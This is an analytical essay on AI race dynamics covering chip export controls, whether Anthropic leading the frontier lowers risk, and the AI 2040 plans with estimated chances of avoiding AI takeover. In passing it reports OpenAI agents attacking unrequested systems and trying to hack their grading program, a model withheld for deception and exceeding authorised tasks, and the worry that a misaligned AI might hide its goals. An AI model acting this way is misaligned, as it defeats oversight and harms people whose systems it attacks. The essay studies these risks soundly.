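Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of export controls, including an end to H200 sales, would raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from six times to 12 times. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, at home or by remote access. Its estimates for 2030 depend on how fast China's own chip production grows.

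| American advantage in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Washington makes deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Washington enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

In the table, if Chinese production grows slowly, strict controls raise the American advantage from 5 times to 17 times, which adds six to 13 months to the lead at Alexander's conversion rate. If Chinese production grows quickly, they raise the advantage from 3 times to 5 times, which adds three to five months.

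Reading down a column assumes that the controls do not affect Chinese chip production. Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, dispute this. They argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance, which would make chip production a mediator. In the extreme case, production grows quickly if the controls are strict and slowly if they aren't. The relevant comparison is then between the bottom right and top left of the table, which are both 5 times. The gap in 2030 would be the same under either policy, although strict controls would have widened it in the meantime.

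That extreme seems unlikely. Alexander argues that China wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and China's refusal of the H200 fits this. However determined China is, it also lacks the necessary machines, which Somala and Bye do not expect it to produce before the 2030s. But a weaker response is quite possible, and it would make the true effect smaller than either column shows.

A related objection, raised in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), is that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with less. But DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of the big American companies, so its success was not much of a test of scarcity. Alexander adds that Chinese models use computing power no more efficiently than American ones.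 He also points out that people who make this argument do not think America should burden its own companies with very strict safety laws to toughen them up.

The size of the gap over time cannot settle these disputes. Washington tends to tighten the rules when China is catching up, so strict controls may coincide with small leads even if the controls work, much as patients on the strongest drugs are often the sickest. The effects of the November 2026 changes are also hard to separate, because American companies were cracking down on distillation while Washington was acting against smuggling and renting. Tencent said that month that its next model would be late, and an analyst in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) blames the shortage of chips. But if Chinese models do fall nine months behind, as Ahmed warned they might, nobody will be able to tell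 from the gap alone how much of it was due to chips.

### What the winner does next

Any American lead would be temporary, and *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* considers what the United States could do with a year or two in front. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking, seek international approval to bomb them, offer China a share of the technology in return for its cooperation, or enjoy the economic growth and wait. The essay argues that any American government would be unlikely to carry out the aggressive options. It also argues that an American success would probably start the race it was meant to win, because China's leaders would see what they had missed and put all their effort into catching up.

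The essay's historical example is the Manhattan Project. The United States set out to build the atomic bomb before Hitler could, and continued after it was clear that Germany had no serious project. This ensured that the Soviet Union would want a bomb too, and the United States had no plan it was willing to carry out to keep its monopoly.

The same question arises for a leader that uses its time well. Suppose American developers spend their whole lead on safety and halve the risk from their own system, from 10% to 5%. China then finishes a system with a 20% risk. If nothing the Americans built can prevent or contain a Chinese accident, the chance that at least one of the two systems causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%. If the United States gives China its safety methods and they halve the Chinese risk too, the figure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%. (All these numbers are invented, and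 they treat the two risks as independent.)

Amodei answers that the rival might never catch up, because the leader's AI keeps improving itself. But that requires the leader to keep developing its AI during the months when, according to the safety argument, it should stop. It could stop first and resume afterwards, but it would need a lead long enough for both, and a lead based on chip controls will shrink as China learns to make its own chips. A country that has agreed with its rival to slow down does not face that deadline, as long as both keep to the agreement.

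## A safety-focused company at the frontier

The argument for an American lead has a counterpart about which company within the United States should lead. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company now builds some of the world's most capable models while warning that such models could be catastrophic. Its supporters reason that if somebody is going to build dangerous AI, it should be a company that worries about the danger. The leading actor here is the company with the most capable AI when systems that could escape human control arrive.

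### What Anthropic says it changes

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives safety research as a major reason for building frontier models. It argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A group that studied only small models might therefore miss both. The document concedes that such research could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology.

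By 2026 the argument had broadened. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a company making careful choices could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk can help society oversee the industry. Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He reports that after a few such messages, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

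This argument makes several causal claims, which need different comparisons. Showing that Anthropic would behave better in the lead than a rival would requires comparing the two as leaders. Showing that Anthropic improves its rivals or policy requires comparing those rivals or laws with what they would have been like without Anthropic.

Only the claim about conduct concerns who leads. Amodei says that the race to the top works best from the front but also works from behind, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. An engineer deciding whether to join Anthropic therefore has to weigh all of these effects, while a forecaster comparing possible leaders mainly needs the claim about conduct.

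### Why a careful company's lead is good news

*Core views* sorts possible futures by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic ones, the techniques of 2023 are already mostly sufficient. In the intermediate ones, safety takes a large scientific effort. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is unsolvable, and Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of this and warn the world so that it can stop developing advanced AI.

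A company that followed this plan could easily stay in front if making AI safe took few resources. If it took a great many, the company would have to slow down and let others pass. AI would also be more dangerous in that case, whoever led, so the resources needed for safety confound the relationship between who leads and how dangerous AI is. The table gives an invented example with two equally likely kinds of future.

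| Safety cost | Share of futures | How often the careful company leads | Catastrophe risk if it leads | Catastrophe risk if another company leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 50% | 5% | 8% |
| High | 50% | 10% | 35% | 40% |

The careful company leads in 300 of 1,000 such futures. Safety is cheap in 250 of those 300, and catastrophe occurs in 30 of the 300, or 10%. Other companies lead in the remaining 700. Safety is expensive in 450 of those 700, and catastrophe occurs in 200 of the 700, or 28.6%. The evidential figures differ by about 19 percentage points.

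Putting the careful company in the lead in all 1,000 futures would make the risk 20%, which is 4 points lower than the 24% if another company were put in the lead. Most of the evidential gap comes from selection. The 300 futures in which the careful company leads would have had a risk of only 13.3% under another leader, because safety takes few resources in most of them.

Even the 4-point gap depends on the company staying careful while it leads. In futures where safety is expensive, the company may have to skip the work that made it different in order to keep its lead. If its risk in those futures rises to 40%, the same as its rivals', the interventional gap falls to 1.5 points. The evidential gap falls only from 18.6 points to 17.7, because the company seldom leads in those futures. Anyone who judged the company by outcomes when it leads would therefore barely notice that it had stopped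 being careful in the futures where care mattered most.

The table can also show how the company's existence affects the risk of catastrophe. Without the company, another always leads and the risk is 24%. With it, catastrophe occurs in 230 of the 1,000 futures, so the risk is 23%. This benefit would disappear if the extra competitor sped up the race enough to add 1 percentage point of risk everywhere. But if the company's published methods cut its rivals' risk by a tenth, the overall risk would fall to 21%. On these numbers, the company does twice as much good by making its rivals safer as by sometimes leading, because the rivals lead in 70% of futures.

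### The case against

Critics of Anthropic argue that commercial pressure will lead a company to drop its safety policy once it becomes inconvenient. Frontier models are so expensive that only large technology companies and big investors can pay for them, and both want a return. A developer that kept refusing to train or release models would lose its funding and chips to one that didn't. The critics' favourite example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and within days he had his job back. In published notes on *Core views*, one reader makes the related complaint that the document never discusses the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, all of whom have strong reasons to accelerate.

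This argument confuses selection with effects. If careful companies run out of money and fall behind, that explains why they rarely lead when safety is expensive, but it doesn't show that a careful company would be a bad leader. If competition were so fierce that the company in the table never led when safety was expensive, the evidential gap would grow to 24 points, but the effect of putting the company in front would still be 4 points, though somebody would have to pay to keep it there.

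The effect would be smaller if staying in front made a careful company careless. High costs and impatient investors are consistent with the company either becoming careless or staying careful, so they do not show which is true.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of speeding up the race. *Core views* says that future founders of the company worked out scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, and then led the effort to train GPT-3. Some critics think this brought dangerous AI years closer, because Google and Chinese companies invested heavily in large language models only after ChatGPT showed there was a market. But the founders did that work at OpenAI, so although it is a reason to regret their earlier choices, it is little evidence of how much Anthropic has sped up the race since.

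The presence of another competitor is more relevant. One participant in a forum discussion argued that a company is 1.5 times as likely to win a race of two as a race of three, so it has more to gain from making the technology safe when it has only one rival. Two companies can also reach an agreement more easily than three.

Another forum commenter thinks that a superintelligent AI controlled by Anthropic would be slightly less likely to kill everyone than one controlled by anyone else, but that the company probably does harm overall by adding competition. The commenter also worries that Anthropic's visible concern for safety could lead people to think regulation is unnecessary. These views are consistent, because the first is about the effect of Anthropic leading and the other two are about the effect of it existing.

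### The defenders' replies

When critics say Anthropic is speeding up the race, its defenders reply that others would have built the technology anyway. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Core views* adds that Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, then began releasing models once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. That was a reasonable defence in 2023, but it does not cover Anthropic now that the company sets the frontier itself.

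Whether others would have filled Anthropic's place is a question about an intervention, and a participant in the forum discussion about races of two and three framed it that way. They began by asking whether human extinction would be less likely if OpenAI forcibly took over Anthropic. They thought not, because they trusted Anthropic's leaders more and expected the remaining companies to keep racing. They did think extinction would be less likely if Google's parent company, Alphabet, took over both. They had once opposed the founding of Anthropic but had since come to approve of it. These are one person's judgments, but the question specifies what changes and what stays the same, which most arguments about Anthropic do not.

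The financial defence of such a company is that safe models are usually better products. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't deceive them, so investors will pay for a good deal of safety. This argument is persuasive when making a model safe takes little time or money, but much weaker if it takes a year and the model would sell well without that work.

### What competition has done to Anthropic's promises

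In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including software that screens users' requests and the models' answers. In a post explaining changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it managed this alone and at reasonable cost, but doubts that it could do the same for more capable models. Protecting a model against the most capable state hackers, for example, is currently impossible according to RAND, and would probably require government help.

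The events of 2025 therefore show how a careful company behaves when safety requires little sacrifice. Critics predict trouble when it requires a large one, and the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bear directly on that prediction. In the original 2023 version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise.

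Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". People still argue about how much the company gave up, and commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about whether the original policy ever meant that Anthropic would pause alone.

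Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay in two cases. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

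Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, where a careful leader would be most useful. This is the best evidence that the effect of an Anthropic lead could be nearer to 1.5 points than 4 in the invented example. But it is evidence about Anthropic's promises, and nobody had seen what the company would do in the situation it feared, which it said in February had not yet arisen. The evidence also lacks a comparison with an Anthropic that had no close rivals.

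Amodei's proposals from November come closest to supplying it. He wants a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's voluntary wait as 14. If Amodei believes the longer wait is right when every company has to observe it, then Anthropic, acting alone, is waiting about a sixth to a quarter as long. Competition may not explain the whole difference, since Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step.

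The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total.

Anthropic also made a larger concession to safety when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was chiefly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced it. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

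The delay counts against the view that any company at the frontier must move as fast as it can. It is less clear how much Anthropic sacrificed by waiting. The company had just sold shares to the public, and Parekh reports that the price was up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, and investors could have been reacting to other news in the same essay. But if investors do reward caution, the critics are wrong about what investors demand, and the delay reveals less about what Anthropic would do if caution lost it money. To attribute the delay to the company's character, one would also need to know how long a rival in its position would have waited.

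### Is the leader any safer?

On 17 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in its index of model capability and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, it had ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first.

Anthropic's place at the top of the ranking shows that a company with its level of caution can lead when safety holds companies back as much as it did in 2026. This should make a forecaster somewhat more confident that safety holds companies back only a little. It could equally mean that Anthropic has become less cautious, since either explanation would help account for its lead. The ranking measures capability, so it cannot separate these explanations or show whether the world is safer than it would be with Gemini on top.

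In October 2026 METR, an outside evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged its report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

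The low risk came largely from the models' limited abilities, so a careless company with similar models would have had much the same protection. The finding therefore provides little evidence that Anthropic's care made the difference. It also doesn't show that the care was useless, since the benefit may appear only when models become more capable. The review was relatively light and based on Anthropic's own report. Nobody has published a matching review of how OpenAI or Google did with models of similar ability, so the METR findings are not enough to judge which company would be the safer leader.

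Two METR assessments from November went deeper, using extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. That reason is defensible for a company that worries about speeding up the race, but the redactions also keep from the public much of the information that the race to the top relies on.

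### Influence on other companies and on governments

Anthropic's strongest evidence of influence is that others copied its safety policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done so. Both GovAI and Anthropic say these frameworks then helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

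Anthropic published its framework first, which suggests that it influenced the later ones, but pressure from governments could also have produced them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish a framework. If Anthropic's example helped persuade the governments, it deserves some credit for that pressure too. To know how much credit Anthropic deserves overall, one would need to know what OpenAI and Google would have published if it had never existed.

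Anthropic's influence on its rivals also makes comparing their conduct an unreliable way to measure its effect. If rivals copied every good practice within weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI would show no difference in conduct, even though Anthropic might have made both much safer. The risk would also be the same whichever of them led, so it matters less which company leads the more the race to the top succeeds.

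The events of September 2026 illustrate how hard it is to assign credit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down in developing new capabilities. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the evaluator access straight away. He wrote that the limits on pace needed other companies to take part and governments to support them.

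About two weeks later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

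OpenAI and Anthropic had common reasons to become more cautious, so this isn't clear evidence of the race to the top, even though Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman had responded favourably to Amodei's essay. One of Amodei's reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. OpenAI would have known about that without Anthropic. Both companies also endorsed a letter about being able to pace AI development, which 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed in the summer, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions may also be a bad product, which would give both companies a commercial reason for caution.

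Whatever its cause, the cancellation suggests that OpenAI will also hold back a model that fails its tests, even when Anthropic is winning the race, as Karpf observed it was that month. This should reduce a forecaster's estimate of how much safer an Anthropic lead would be than an OpenAI one, by an amount that depends on why OpenAI acted. If it was following Anthropic's example, OpenAI might have been less careful without that example. OpenAI was also behind at the time, and its restraint, like China's, may not last once it leads. It is unknown what Anthropic would have done with the same test results.

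OpenAI's agents ran out of control and attacked other systems, but Amodei warns against treating this as evidence in Anthropic's favour. He says that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the worst one had happened to it. Comparing the companies would require the rate of such incidents for equally capable agents doing similar work.

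Anthropic's record with governments is mixed. In February it said that federal action on safety had moved slowly and that politicians had come to care more about competitiveness. In November Amodei could point out that a White House accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord followed both his essay and the OpenAI incident, so the timing doesn't establish which prompted it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals for legislation have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

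Karpf objects that AI companies should not set their own rules, least of all the company that is ahead. The leader has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, because a slowdown can preserve its lead. Amodei's support for a general limit is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's character than the six-week delay, which its rivals did not have to match.

His plan for evaluators would produce some of the missing evidence if every frontier company adopted it. The same outsiders, with the same access, could record which safety work each company cut when a rival was about to overtake it, and what each did after a failed test. Those records would allow a fair comparison of the companies' behavior, but they could not show how OpenAI or Google would have behaved if Anthropic had never entered the race.

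## The AI 2040 scenarios and their probabilities

Since nobody can rerun history without Anthropic, one alternative is to invent a future that splits in two at a decision and follow both branches. The best-known scenarios of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its July 2026 scenario describes several plans the United States might follow. One author estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under most of these plans, giving 72% for the plan the group recommends and 25% for the one it considers most likely.

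The leading actor here is the country, company or project with the most capable AI when systems that could take over arrive. The 47-percentage-point difference between the two figures would be the safety gained by changing plans only if both figures described the same mix of worlds under different plans.

### Two endings with the same past

The group's first scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was a forecast in which AI takes over the work of building smarter AI in 2027. In the "race" ending, competition between the United States and China leads to a loss of human control. The group finished that ending first, then wrote a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome as well.

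The two endings share a past, so they come close to the minimal rewrite that historians ask for. But the hopeful branch was written to be hopeful, so its good outcome is not independent evidence that slowing down works. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) likens the slowdown to a hail mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football, that is allowed to succeed to show that success was possible in theory. The two endings include a route from a decision to survival, but no estimate of how often it would work.

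### Plans sorted by political will

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assigned probabilities to a similar set of scenarios. He sorted plans by how much political will there is and how much time the leader can spare (Greenblatt, 2025).

| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
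| B | The US government | A lead of 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Those two futures also differ in other ways, such as how worried governments are, how much time is available and who is in charge of safety. A company's safety team cannot choose Plan A, and no one would choose Plan E, which describes a situation where effort is best spent creating more political will.

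Greenblatt's figures are therefore useful for judging how dangerous each situation is, but they do not imply that signing a treaty would cut the risk from 75% to 7%. A world in which almost nobody makes an effort could hardly produce such a treaty, so imagining that it did fails Fearon's test, which requires that the background facts could still have held if the imagined change had happened.

### The plans in AI 2040

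Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. In its story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the United States chooses a plan in 2029. Without intervention, AI research would become fully automated in 2030.

Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance. They pause training, account for the world's AI chips and then publish almost all AI research, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. No company or country leads by much, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

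The United States stays ahead in the other four:

- **Plan B** merges the main American developers into a single project that the president ultimately controls. The United States sabotages Chinese AI, either by cyberattack and pressure on supply chains or by physical attack, and spends the extra lead on safety.
- **Plan C+** leaves the companies separate but slows them by at least two months through domestic regulation, helped by measures such as export controls.
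- **Plan C** has no such regulation. The leading company gives up at least a month of its lead for safety.
- **Plan D** has companies racing at nearly full speed while spending a small share of their resources on safety, at least 1%.

The scenarios also include Plan S, an indefinite halt, which the authors think might be better than Plan A but expect to break down. Eli Lifland compared the other plans in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises Lifland's estimates and five authors' odds that each plan will happen. "Takeoff" here is the time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over.

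| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely, with estimates ranging from 25% (Lifland) to 50% (Thomas Larsen, the lead author). The odds depend on how loosely one defines a plan. For example, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it".

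Estimates differ most for the plans that leave little time for safety. For Plan C as described in the story, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of misaligned takeover at about 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. For Plan D, individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt), while for Plan A they all fall between 70% and 81%.

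Lifland's figures for Plan C show that the wording of a condition can matter. He estimates a takeover risk of about 50% for the version in the story, but his 40% chance of avoiding takeover in the table implies a 60% risk. The difference may arise because the table covers the various ways a company might carry out the plan, including ones worse than the story's.

### What the 2029 condition leaves open

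Lifland's figures assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. This makes the comparison fairer, because a failed attempt counts against its plan and no plan gets credit for starting years before another. However, Hamamoto's account of this assumption mentions only the attempt and its date, and doesn't fix how hard AI is to align, how worried politicians are or how far ahead the United States is.

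A forecaster could therefore give an evidential figure, which includes what a president's choice of Plan A would reveal about the government, or an interventional one. The AI Futures Project seems to want the interventional figure. It describes carrying out Plan A as a recommendation and only the effects as predictions. The plans also branch off from one story at the same point, as the endings of *AI 2027* did. But a forecaster has to imagine a White House that would attempt Plan A, and may credit that administration with other virtues without noticing.

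Starting Plan A in early 2029 could mean starting before or after AI research is fully automated. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours, so he gives about a 50% chance that an attempt in early 2029 would begin after it. In the story, the attempt begins about a year before automation. Slower progress would give politicians more time to become concerned and researchers more time to work on safety, so it could make both Plan A and a good outcome more likely.

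### How political concern could produce both

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story's main assumption is that the United States is wise and foresighted "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. In the story, a series of alarming events persuades the American government that it is losing control, and a statesmanlike president proposes a joint regime to China.

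A government like that would probably reduce the risk even if China refused. It might fund more safety research, hire people who understand AI and act on a failed safety test. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* says the plan's broad outline is close to what the reviewer would expect from fairly competent governments. A forum commenter who prefers a full halt thinks Plan A makes sense only if governance turns out surprisingly good. If they are right, an attempt at Plan A would be evidence that the government is competent, as well as making AI safer.

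The next table gives an invented example of how much this could matter. It sorts 1,000 futures by the level of political concern in early 2029, before anyone chooses a plan. The remaining futures follow other plans.

| Political concern | Futures with Plan A | Futures with Plan D | Chance of avoiding takeover under A | Chance of avoiding takeover under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (300 futures) | 81 | 40 | 74% | 43% |
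| Low (700 futures) | 9 | 360 | 54% | 23% |

Plan A happens in 9% of these futures and Plan D in 40%, both within the ranges given in AI 2040. The chances of avoiding takeover average 72% across the Plan A futures and 25% across the Plan D futures, matching Lifland's estimates. But in each row, where the level of concern is fixed, replacing Plan D with Plan A adds only 31 points. The other 16 points of the 47-point gap are the selection term. High concern adds 20 points under either plan and is present in 90% of Plan A futures but only 10% of Plan D futures, so it contributes 0.8 × 20 = 16 points.

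With this sorting of futures, the selection term is 0.8 times what concern is worth by itself. If concern is worth 10 points, selection accounts for 8 points of the 47-point gap, and if concern is worth 30, selection accounts for 24. For selection to explain the whole gap, concern would have to be worth 59 points and the plan would have to have no effect. That is hard to believe, because Lifland also estimates that Plan A would allow a million researcher-years of safety work and Plan D only 200. It is easy to imagine that selection accounts for about a third of the gap, and half is possible, but the published estimates don't determine the share.

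Comparing Plan A with Plan B avoids some of this problem. A president who merges the country's AI companies and sabotages China's projects is presumably also very worried about AI, so the 22-point gap between those plans is less likely to reflect a difference in concern. It may still reflect a difference in judgement, but this gap is a better guide to what cooperation adds than the 47-point gap between Plans A and D.

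### Where Plan A would make the most difference

In the invented table, Plan A helps as much under an indifferent government as under a worried one. This assumption is generous, because the deal has to last for years and a government that never cared much about the danger would probably enforce it less carefully. Lifland puts the chance that the deal dissolves or loses much of its effect within five years at roughly 35–40%.

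Suppose instead that the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D is 25% whatever the level of concern, and that Plan A adds only 10 points when concern is low. To keep the average at 72%, the chance under Plan A with high concern must then be about 76%, a gain of 51 points. In the futures where the United States would otherwise follow Plan D, 90% of which have low concern, imposing Plan A would add an average of

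0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 51 ≈ 14 points.

Those are the futures a campaigner for Plan A most wants to change, and promising a 47-point improvement in them would overstate the benefit more than threefold.

A campaign might also change how worried politicians are, in which case their concern would be a mediator. In the earlier table, going from low concern and Plan D to high concern and Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 23% to 74%. This 51-point gain is slightly larger than Lifland's gap. So "do Plan A" can mean getting a president to sign a deal or building the political movement that would make presidents want one, and the second could raise the chance of avoiding takeover much more.

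Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so he expects this to slow both countries. On that view, Plan C+ could be the first stage of Plan A. If Lifland's 45% for Plan C+ covers only futures that stop at domestic regulation, it would then understate the value of attempting the plan.

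### Alignment difficulty and the size of the lead

Political concern makes Plan A look better than it is, but the difficulty of alignment could make it look worse than it is. If AI is hard to align, models may cause frightening incidents that make governments more willing to make a deal. Plan A futures would then include a larger share of the worlds in which AI is most dangerous.

Suppose alignment is hard in 60% of Plan A futures and 40% of Plan D futures, and hard alignment lowers the chance of avoiding takeover by 30 points under either plan. This makes Plan A look 6 points worse than it is. Correcting for both this and the 16 points from political concern in the first example would put the plan's effect at 47 − 16 + 6 = 37 points.

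This correction applies only if people can see that alignment is hard. Kokotajlo warns in the 80,000 Hours interview that a clever misaligned system might hide its goals until it no longer had a reason to. In that case, nobody would be alarmed beforehand, and governments would be no more likely to choose Plan A in the worlds where it was most needed.

The difficulty of alignment also affects how much good the plan does. Kokotajlo's 10% for Plan D and the authors' range of 70–81% for Plan A imply that he expects a gap of at least 60 points between the two plans. Greenblatt's 55% for Plan D implies a gap of at most 26, probably because he thinks alignment needs less time, so an extra five years matters less. The two gaps differ by at least 34 points, about twice the selection term in the invented example. For anyone using Lifland's table, the difficulty of alignment is therefore at least as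 much of a concern as selection.

The American lead could also affect the choice of plan. AI 2040 expects China to accept a deal partly because China is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. If China caught up, that reason would disappear just as the race became more dangerous. Plan A would therefore be more likely in futures with a wide American lead, and those futures may be safer under the other plans too.

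### The company in Plan C

Plan C is the scenario in *AI 2040* closest to the argument for a careful company at the frontier. By definition, its leader has a large enough lead to give some of it up, and is willing to do so. But *AI 2040* says the winner of the race will probably not have much of a lead and will not slow down alone to reduce the risk.

In the story, the leading company reluctantly pauses just before automating its research. Its competitors catch up and China narrows the gap. The companies then tell the president that they could use 20% of their computing power for safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and AI resumes improving itself.

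In Lifland's figures, takeoff lasts roughly five weeks longer under Plan C (about 1.1 years) than under Plan D (about one year), yet the chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Plan B adds another one or two years to takeoff but raises that chance by only 10 more points.

The five weeks may be unusually valuable because they come near the end of development. More spending on safety could also explain much of the rise. But a company willing to give up part of its lead would probably be more careful in other ways, such as acting on a worrying test result instead of explaining it away. The more of the 15 points this carefulness explains, the less it would help to pass a law forcing a careless company to pause for five weeks.

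The 15 points also do not simply measure the benefit of putting a careful company in front, because slowing down is easier when a company has a large lead or when safety work takes few resources. A fair comparison would give the careful and the careless company the same lead and an equally difficult alignment problem.

### What writing a scenario out can separate

The main defence offered for the AI 2040 method is "scenario scrutiny", the view that most proposals for AI policy prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) adds that nobody has publicly worked through rival proposals in nearly as much depth, which makes contradictions in them easier to miss.

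Detail makes the causal steps in a scenario easier to check. The story has to explain why China agrees, how inspectors find the chips and what happens if the deal collapses. If it did collapse, each country would lose the data centres it had built within its rival's reach, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres in 2030. This objection is useful because it identifies a step that Plan A relies on and Plan D does not.

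A reader can test the rest of the story in the same way, by asking which steps depend on the deal. The extra years of research do, because without a deal either country could break the pause, so they count as an effect of the plan. A president's good judgement is part of the background, since a wise president might hold office even when China refuses to negotiate.

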